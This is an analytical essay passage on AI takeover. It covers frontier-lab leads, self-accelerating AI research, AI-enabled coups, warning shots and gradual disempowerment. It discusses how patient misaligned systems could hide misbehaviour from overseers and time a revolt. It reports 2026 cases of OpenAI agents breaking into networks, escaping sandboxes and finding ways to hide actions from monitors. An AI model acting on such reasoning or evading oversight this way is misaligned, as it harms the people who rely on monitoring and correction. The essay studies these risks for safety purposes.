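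Disease is the hardest factor to carry over to AI. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and an epidemic and civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that Europeans didn't conquer most African societies until the late nineteenth century, although some had technology no better than the Aztecs'. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. The limited claim seems safer. Afonso succeeded without a plague, but he had better ships than his opponents and was trying to hold ports rather than conquer the empires behind them.

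Famous conquerors are also a biased sample. In reply to a question about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered the Americas, found little, and starved or met a similar end. He didn't know how many attempts had failed elsewhere. Even the successful conquests took longer than their dates suggest. The Spanish left many native rulers in place and worked through them, and took direct control only much later.

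Cortés's allies may be the most useful part of the comparison for AI. Many of them joined him because they resented Aztec rule. They supplied almost all of his soldiers for the final assault on the capital, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. People in a government might similarly let an AI adviser direct their campaign against a rival because they expected to be in charge afterwards.

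## Are the leads between AI developers growing or shrinking?

No AI model has held a long public lead since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

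Short stays at the top could mean that rivals are close or that companies release models often, since a company can replace its own best model without losing the lead. The scores are a better guide. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the gap between first and last is less than four months of progress. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro includes the Google and Anthropic scores, so the order is also uncertain.

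Open models, whose weights anyone can download, show roughly how long an ability stays exclusive to the leading companies. To measure their lag, Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds the last date on which the best model overall wasn't significantly better. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

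Open models lag the frontier by only four months if they count as having caught up once their scores are within the margin of error. If they have to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which the frontier takes almost seven months to gain. Developers of open models also seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private tests may have used poorly hosted copies of the open models.

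These lags only measure how long it took to match earlier models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model did. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to reach that score.

Hacking would be especially useful in a takeover, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got about as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. These lags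 are shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

In the newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own measure of hacking ability. Earlier estimates used different tests, so this one doesn't show that the gap widened again over the summer. Public leads are a matter of months, and the measurements conflict on whether they are growing or shrinking.

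### Models that outsiders can't test

A developer's best model may not be on any public list. Suppose one company finishes a model in January but releases it in May, and a rival finishes an equally good one in May and releases it immediately. The index shows a tie, although the first company was four months ahead and may already have something better.

Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its May table lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no score. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal.

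Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview before its public release to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but it suggests that a model can matter a lot while few people have access to it. Rivals may be hiding models too, so the true lead could be smaller or larger than it appears from public models.

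### When a head start compounds

AI that speeds up AI research could make a small lead much more valuable. If AI systems did all the research into better AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, each improvement would have an effect like adding research staff. But each discovery would also leave fewer easy ideas to find, so the next one would take more work.

Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if

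r > 1

This comes from a standard economic model of innovation, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies to AI. The model is dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β), where A is software quality, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r, the ratio λ/β, being greater than 1.

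If the first doubling takes six months and twice the effort produces twice the progress at any given moment (λ = 1), the next ones take this long:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress after AI can fully automate AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The simulation assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. Forethought's central estimate of r is about 1.2, but its range of 0.4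 to 3.6 includes values at which progress fizzles out.

At today's pace, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points on Epoch's index, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Muse Spark. A customer might not notice the difference. If ten years of progress took one year, a three-month lead would equal 35 points, about the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The follower would still be only three months behind, but during those months its systems might be far too weak to compete.

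All of this depends on the value of r, for which the evidence is poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence and argues that earlier estimates rest on flawed data and models.

### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress can already sustain its own acceleration while humans are still involved. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the result must exceed 1:

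return to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better software > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1 and the last quantity at 6.5. For research to accelerate by itself, each additional point on Epoch's index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point, which is below 15%, so research doesn't yet seem to be accelerating by itself.

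This conclusion is fragile. The 15% assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and other published estimates of that rate would change the threshold:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, 9% would be enough. The table also assumes that research input triples each year. It may now be growing faster, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster-growing input would mean a lower return on each unit, which would raise the threshold.

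The fourfold gain is doubtful too. It comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Researchers also spend a lot of money on experiments, and faster coding doesn't make those cheaper. If labour is a third of research costs, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by about 1.6, an increase of 3% per point.

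However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent surge. If productivity had grown by a factor of only 1.5 over the first ten points, each of the last six would have added almost 18%.

Anthropic's other figures are rising but are also hard to interpret. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI makes it easy to write more lines without necessarily making more progress. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is more relevant to r, because choosing the right experiment is a part of research that people expected to be hard for AI. But Anthropic is measuring its own models on its own work, and outsiders have almost none of the spending data they would need to check its figures.

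### What lets rivals catch up?

Followers don't have to repeat the leader's whole search. Once a new method works, rivals know it's worth looking for. They can also train their own models on answers from the leader's models, a practice called distillation, or hire the leader's staff, who may leave their files behind but still remember which experiments failed. Followers' models are often cheaper as well. One attempt to attack AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was a weaker attacker.

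Theft could close a gap between developers overnight, and AI may be making theft easier. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers may also be slow to detect a break-in. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents breaking into its research network, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably try harder to stay hidden than those agents did.

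A developer that steals the leader's model still needs chips to run it. If the leader has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the model and far more experiments, so computing power protects a lead against theft. It also limits how quickly the leader can extend that lead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million automated researchers would have plenty of ideas but would have to wait for computing power to test them. Some new algorithms might also help only in much larger training runs, and more chips aren't always easy to get or house. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

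AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. Total cost falls by about half, and further improvements to that stage save almost nothing. The leader would get what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", and a follower could catch up while the other stage limited the leader's progress.

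### Threatening the front-runner

A lead might also shrink because rivals sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive advantage. They call this stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, and escalate to attacks on data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to race for dominance.

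The nuclear comparison is weak on the question of when to act. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a rival would have to sabotage an AI project before the project gained a decisive advantage, and it's unclear how the rival would know that the time had come. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI research can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and in which rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification. A rival that waited for visible acceleration might therefore act too late, but if it reacted to every burst of progress, it might attack a harmless project. Satellites wouldn't help much if the acceleration came from software, because the leader wouldn't have to build anything new.

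Supporters could answer that rivals don't need certainty, because a leader who knows that nervous rivals might attack early has a reason to slow down or let inspectors in. But sabotage may delay the leader by only a few months if it has copies of its models elsewhere. An attack on a data centre could also start a war, which is when Christiano expects misaligned systems to have a chance to take control.

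### From better software to power

A developer with a large software lead doesn't yet have power over the world, because factories and energy supplies may not keep up. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in areas with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming, than across the whole economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

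If AI did eventually speed up the whole economy, a lead in time would become a growing lead in size, which could help one country outgrow the rest, as Davidson argues. Suppose two equally large countries go through the same boom, one exactly a year after the other. The first doubling of output takes four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before:

| Years since the leader's boom began | Leader's last doubling took | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
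|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 1 year | 2 times |
| 7.5 | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 7.75 | 3 months | 4.8 times |

The follower is never more than a year behind. If output had kept doubling every four years, the leader would have stayed 1.2 times as large as the follower, and at today's growth of 3% a year, a one-year lead makes the leader only 3% larger. The example ignores trade, which would pass some of the leader's gains to the follower, and physical limits, which would probably stop such rapid doublings eventually. A leader that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to restrict what it sold, and other countries would have years to notice.

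A small group could take a shorter route by seizing a country that is already powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways to do this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems built to obey him. A company's executives could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

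The plotters in Singh's study of military coups had to persuade other officers that they had already won. A plotter whose army consisted mostly of obedient machines would have fewer people to persuade. Such a coup wouldn't work yet, because no country's army relies on AI to that extent. Governments could also guard against one by requiring several people to approve important orders or by having outsiders inspect military systems for hidden loyalties.

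A coup also doesn't require a lead over every other developer. Five companies could be level with one another and all be far ahead of the ministries that regulate them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary spike in power that they could use to capture institutions. Even a lead of a few months could be enough, since most coups succeed or fail within days.

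## Would a sudden ending be preceded by warnings?

Many people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect plenty of warning shots, which are harmful but recoverable AI failures that reveal a larger danger. These failures might give people a second chance, much as a failed coup can put a government on its guard before a better-planned one.

### The hopeful case

In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced it to its probable causes, including a worn wire near a leaky coolant pipe and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven Apollo crews that later set out to land on the Moon did so. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), tells this story to show what AI developers can't yet do. But the story also illustrates what optimists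 hope would follow a warning from AI. Developers would learn which safety methods break as systems improve, and governments would get reasons to regulate that don't depend on theory.

An alignment researcher defended this view in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researcher compared successive AI models to a series of employees. The current one does short coding jobs, and later ones do an intern's work, manage teams, run a town and then govern a province. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher didn't rule this out, but expected many failures of growing size first. In the researcher's view, if disaster still came, it would be because people had missed many chances to prevent it rather than because they had only one.

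The researcher also expected enough time between the stages for people to learn from them. If the length of the tasks AI can do quadruples every year, there should be noticeable gaps between AI that matches the best hacker of 2025, the best hacking team and the best government agency. People could test their safety methods at each stage, with help from AI.

The philosopher William MacAskill emphasizes that help. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as saying that people have to align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align the next, and so on upwards, rather than align a vastly superior AI by themselves.

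Misaligned systems might also have reason to act before they are likely to succeed. A commenter in the non-review discussion pointed out that a system with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to come after it. Companies have been replacing their best models every few months, so many systems could face that choice. At those odds, nine in ten attempts would fail.

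### When failures become rarer

Christiano was less hopeful about warnings. He wrote in *What failure looks like* that people may not manage a response until they get a clear warning shot, because the overall risk is hard to measure and reducing it may be expensive. But if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

How bad this is depends on how far misbehaviour yields to quick fixes, such as adding cameras or marking down a particular kind of fraud:

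| How well quick fixes work | What people see | How it probably ends |
|---|---|---|
| They work however capable the systems become | Failures become rarer | The systems stay safe |
| They work until the systems are very capable | Failures become rarer | The systems revolt suddenly |
| They never work | Failures continue and grow | People stop in time, or disasters wear them down |

Someone might at first consider these three possibilities equally likely. If failures then became rarer for five years, they could rule out the bottom row. This would raise the probability that the fixes will keep working from a third to a half, and the probability of a sudden revolt would rise by the same amount. Meanwhile, people would have handed over more work because of the good record.

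Quick fixes can also make the case in the middle row more likely because, like the tests described earlier, they catch careless systems but not patient ones. This does little harm if honest systems are easy to train, but if they aren't, each round of fixes selects for patient systems.

Current AI systems still fail publicly. The supplement criticises developers for retraining a misbehaving model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. Its example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after the press linked it to cases of psychosis and suicide. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds in his reply to MacAskill that safeguards developers painstakingly trained into a model can fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

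A commenter under the non-review therefore wanted companies to get failure rates close to zero on tasks their models can already do before building stronger models. Another warned that researchers who aim for zero will treat every fall in the rate as progress. Both have a point, because small failures that persist are bad for users but also show that the fixes aren't yet hiding every problem.

Systems with more foresight might never produce those small failures. In Christiano's 2021 story, the scandal of the factory and its colluding auditors alerts people. If the AI systems on both sides could foresee that somebody would eventually check, they would deal honestly for years, until they could commit a fraud that nobody could punish. So the number of warnings depends partly on whether systems learn to plan long-term before or after developers learn to give them the right goals. The agents in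 the Hugging Face attack showed little such patience, since they left investigators a huge written record.

The alignment researcher replied to the idea of patient systems by arguing that a model that waits for its successors to take over must care about a distant result, act covertly now, and regard those successors as being on its side. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting, because its developer will have retired it before the chance arrives. The researcher thought these traits were unlikely to appear all at once, without weaker versions that people could notice. This is probably the strongest argument that some warnings will come, but it is weaker for a model that stays in service for years or helps to train its own replacement.

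### How people could waste a warning

An event serves as a warning only if people draw the right conclusion from it. The writer Gwern made this point about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically in 2023. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes him saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another.

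The supplement predicts that this problem will get worse, because any AI whose failure we could recover from is probably fairly weak, and companies could use the disaster to argue for more capable AI. If terrorists used AI to design a deadly virus, companies could say that the real danger was bad people, and that they needed better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. If the terrorists had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say that it needed to be clever enough to see through tricks.

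*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event would have to meet to bring about restraint. It must happen early enough for a response, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and somebody must have a policy ready. On these criteria, vividness matters more than technical damage. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked an American fuel company without touching its pipeline controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and the resulting petrol queues led the White House to get involved.

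A pandemic that began with AI would be vivid enough but would do badly on other criteria. Researchers still can't say where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus designed with AI's help might look natural. Governments would also turn to AI for vaccines and monitoring. Armed robots would be a poor warning because people get used to them one step at a time. When Ukraine sends machines into battle, it can say that they spare soldiers' lives.

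If an event has an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the conditions are independent, it has only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But with ten such events, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. That figure is too high if the events all fail for the same reason, such as governments always responding by buying more AI. But the conditions are rather strict, since a warning fails them if people respond with stronger defences instead of restraining AI. Better security at power stations would do little against a misaligned superintelligence, but it might mean that weaker systems need more strength to revolt.

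Covid-19 shows that even an enormous shock can fail to change policy. It killed between 15 and 35 million people, and some experts suspect that it escaped from a laboratory. The supplement argues that even a remote chance of such an escape should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses deadlier, but as of August 2025 this research continued largely unrestricted. The supplement contrasts this with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and saw their opportunity. A minor AI accident could similarly lead to strict controls on AI if the people who wanted them were ready.

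Small disasters might also leave people weaker. An AI adviser that misled ministers could destroy public trust in government, and a malfunctioning weapon could wreck a city. In the earlier example of systems whose strength grows by 50% a year, a disaster that lowered the strength they need to revolt from 100 to 80 would bring the revolt forward by about six and a half months. The disaster would help people overall only if it also delayed or weakened the systems enough to push the revolt back by more than that.

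### Do lessons from weak systems carry over?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even perfectly understood warnings wouldn't guarantee that developers' safety methods will work once AI is able to kill everyone and resist correction. Developers can test the methods as often as they like before then, but afterward the methods must keep AI from ever trying to do either. If they fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

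The supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Before putting your colleague Bob in charge of the country, you could make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour would tell you little about what he would do with an army. You might try to read his mind instead, but you'd need a theory of how minds change when they gain real power, and nobody could fully check that theory beforehand. (The alignment researcher's series of employees was a reply to this analogy.)

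One critic agreed that the two situations differ but questioned whether the differences matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A defender of the book answered that they matter because a system that could confidently take over has an incentive to betray people, which it mostly lacked before. The alignment researcher then rejected the idea of a single moment of power, arguing that hacking, weapons design and other dangerous abilities will mature at different times, so each model would be only a slightly harder test than the last.

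The defender's best evidence was that training methods often seem to work under light pressure but fail under heavy pressure, when a system finds ways to score well without doing what people intended. The researcher accepted that things could get worse with scale, but expected people to notice. In the book's story, an AI called Sable turns dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. The researcher didn't believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after such a run.

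Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what a good record is worth. If a method has worked n times out of n, and one knows nothing else, the chance that it works next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten generations of well-behaved models, the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next generation will also behave well. If the eleventh were the first that could take over, the remaining 8% would be a terrible risk, though far from certain doom. But the rule assumes that the eleventh test resembles the first ten, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. If the early models behaved well only because they couldn't win, their behavior is almost no evidence of how the eleventh will behave.

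Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, objected to its certainty. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she wrote that she would accept the claim that the chance of death is unacceptably high, but she didn't think the book had proved, as it set out to, that no current plan can work. She also said she didn't think gradual progress guarantees safety. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the book can't establish what will happen before the first superhuman system.

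Bensinger answered MacAskill that gradual progress helps about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He compared having more time to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, which makes success likelier, but they'll still probably fail. He said he considered today's safety work relevant but insufficient. He also noted that the disaster in the book begins with AI stuck at around human level, so its argument doesn't depend on a single jump from weak AI to superintelligence. Smooth progress is also uncertain. Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise his estimate of a fast takeoff to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he has since lost it.

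MacAskill replied that he puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1–10%, supports ways to slow AI development, and considers the present situation crazy. He asked how anyone could be confident that all the work people will do, with AI's help and extra time, won't be enough. Bensinger's comparison to alchemists doesn't justify that confidence, because it assumes that the problem is as hard as making gold.

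Smooth progress doesn't close the gap, as the book rightly argues, because incentives can change abruptly while ability grows steadily. But its critics are right that this shows only that the last test is different, and people could still pass it. Much depends on whether a tendency to act covertly would appear in weaker models first. So far it has, which favours the critics, but only as long as developers look for the causes of this tendency instead of just training models to stop showing it.

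### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Warnings can be subtler than disasters. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) collects evidence that very different systems change in similar ways as they approach a sudden shift. A clear lake may absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then abruptly turn murky. As it nears that point, it recovers more slowly from each disturbance, its state on one day becomes more like its state the day before, and its swings may get larger. Similarly, if somebody slowly flattens a bowl with a marble in it, the marble takes longer to roll back to the middle after each push.

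The earlier model of a revolt does the same as the average system's threshold falls towards the tipping point of about 21.5%. If a software fault makes 100 extra systems revolt, the number that copy them in the next wave depends on how close the tipping point is:

| Average threshold | Extra systems that copy the 100 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5 |
| 25% | 21 |
| 22% | 61 |

At the tipping point, 100 rebels would attract 100 more, and the disturbance would never die out. An overseer who watched small disturbances would see the danger rising long before the revolt.

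Unlike a lake, AI systems might understand what the overseer was doing, and they could then refuse to copy the faulty ones until a revolt was sure to succeed. The overseer would see no followers, just as in a very stable system. A crowd in which everyone would rebel once one other person did would also give no sign. Slower recovery signals a gradual approach to a threshold, but Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that a rare, violent event can push a system past the threshold from a safe distance, without these signs. Christiano's war or natural disaster could do this.

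The method may work better on people's dependence on AI than on AI's intentions. Repairs after the CrowdStrike outage took about ten days. If repairs after an outage of the same size took 20 days in 2028 and 40 in 2030, people would know they were losing the ability to manage without their machines. This measurement doesn't require AI systems to reveal their goals, though systems that did the repairs could distort it.

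### The warnings of 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was the kind of failure the hopeful case predicts. It was unauthorised, sudden and recoverable, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which left little room to argue about who was to blame. But it wasn't vivid, since it caused no deaths or petrol queues.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it stopped training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

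On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI's largest training run began, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred its models from the internet and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

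Governments did less. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the July attack. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the companies would police themselves, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. None of these measures required a developer to stop anything.

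OpenAI's response had clearly improved by September. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were responsible. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the September pause on the day of the escape. OpenAI's tests also made other people safer by uncovering a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software uses. By 23 October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

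The same record also supports the pessimists. An agent got out again less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, by a route that the first repairs had missed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

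The year's events therefore support the hopeful view that warnings will come, but also the pessimistic view that people will change little because of them. Eleven days may have been a reasonable response to a minor escape. But nearly all the repairs OpenAI described concerned containment, such as patches, network restrictions and monitoring. After such repairs, a clean record could mean either that a system has stopped trying to escape or that it is waiting for a better chance.

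## Is the difference between gradual and sudden about the path or only the ending?

A clean safety record would be easier to interpret if people agreed on what losing control would look like. In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover, which they defined as AI systems with undesirable goals ending up making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three of the stories came from Christiano, one from Kokotajlo, and two from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The last was the older story in which one project leaps ahead.

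Clarke and Martin could tell the stories apart by asking whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what the systems want. Only the question about ability is about speed, and it concerns the path. Sorting the stories by their endings as well gives four groups:

| | Sudden ending | Gradual ending |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ability jumps suddenly** | One project leaps ahead | The "flash economy" |
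| **AI ability rises without a jump** | Influence-seeking systems revolt; systems that want good reports seize the sensors; one project gains a decisive advantage | People slowly lose the ability to steer; the "production web" |

Three of the five stories without a jump end suddenly. This is weak evidence about the real odds, because people write such stories to argue that something could happen.

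The production web scenario begins with software that manages staff better than managers do. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading with one another, too fast for human-run banks to keep up, and within a few years most of these companies have replaced their workers and paid them off generously. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are bad for humanity, their factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

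Critch retells this story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that keep up. It ends the same way each time because competition drives it, regardless of which company or system takes the next step.

The flash economy gets there much faster. On day 1 a company releases free software for building automated organisations that make deals by themselves. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. The organisations spend the rest of the year building factories and giving away houses. In the second year they get the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders, and start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory can produce five others in a day, so with unlimited materials one would become 60 million in ten days. But nobody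 launches an attack on humanity. As in the slower story, people die when the things they need gradually run out.

So a fast path can end slowly, but the flash economy belongs in the right-hand column only if the ending is the day people die. If the ending is when they lost any chance of stopping the factories, probably during the second year, it was nearly as abrupt as the path.

The speed of an ending also doesn't depend on whether any AI seeks power. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems that detect an attack and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. He also imagines a slow version, in which both sides reluctantly build ever deadlier robots until nobody is left.

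Experts have disagreed about which of these stories is most likely. A 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to say how it had probably happened. On average they gave 16% to one system leaping ahead, 16% to a takeover by influence-seeking systems, 18% to a gradual loss of control, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other causes. The takeover and the gradual loss of control, the two stories without a jump, got 34 points together, and almost half of those went to the takeover, which is the one that ends suddenly.

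Respondents disagreed much more than these averages show, and several of the "other" answers were variations on the first three stories. The survey also came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so it records what a small field thought then, and many of them may have changed their minds.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

In Part I of his 2019 essay, Christiano argues that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. If you want to convince Bob to vote for Alice, you can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder because you have no similar measure of success, so you need to understand what he cares about and what Alice would do. Machine learning is extremely good at trial and error, and Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals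 that aren't.

A police force, for example, could reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. If its software started making crimes harder to report, people would notice and choose a better measure. They could keep correcting such mistakes for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct. People would then automate the correcting too, and judge the correcting software by some other easy measure. Anyone who then tried to change society's direction would have to compete with millions of systems that are each very good at pursuing something simple.

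Christiano thought there might never be a particular moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Thoughtful people would disagree in good faith about whether the aims of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a broader version of this argument and called the process gradual disempowerment. They argued that states and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose a government gets two-thirds of its taxes from wages. A general strike could bankrupt it within months, so it has to listen to strikers. If AI companies later pay nine-tenths of its taxes, it can ignore a strike. The government would then depend much less on its citizens,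 even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

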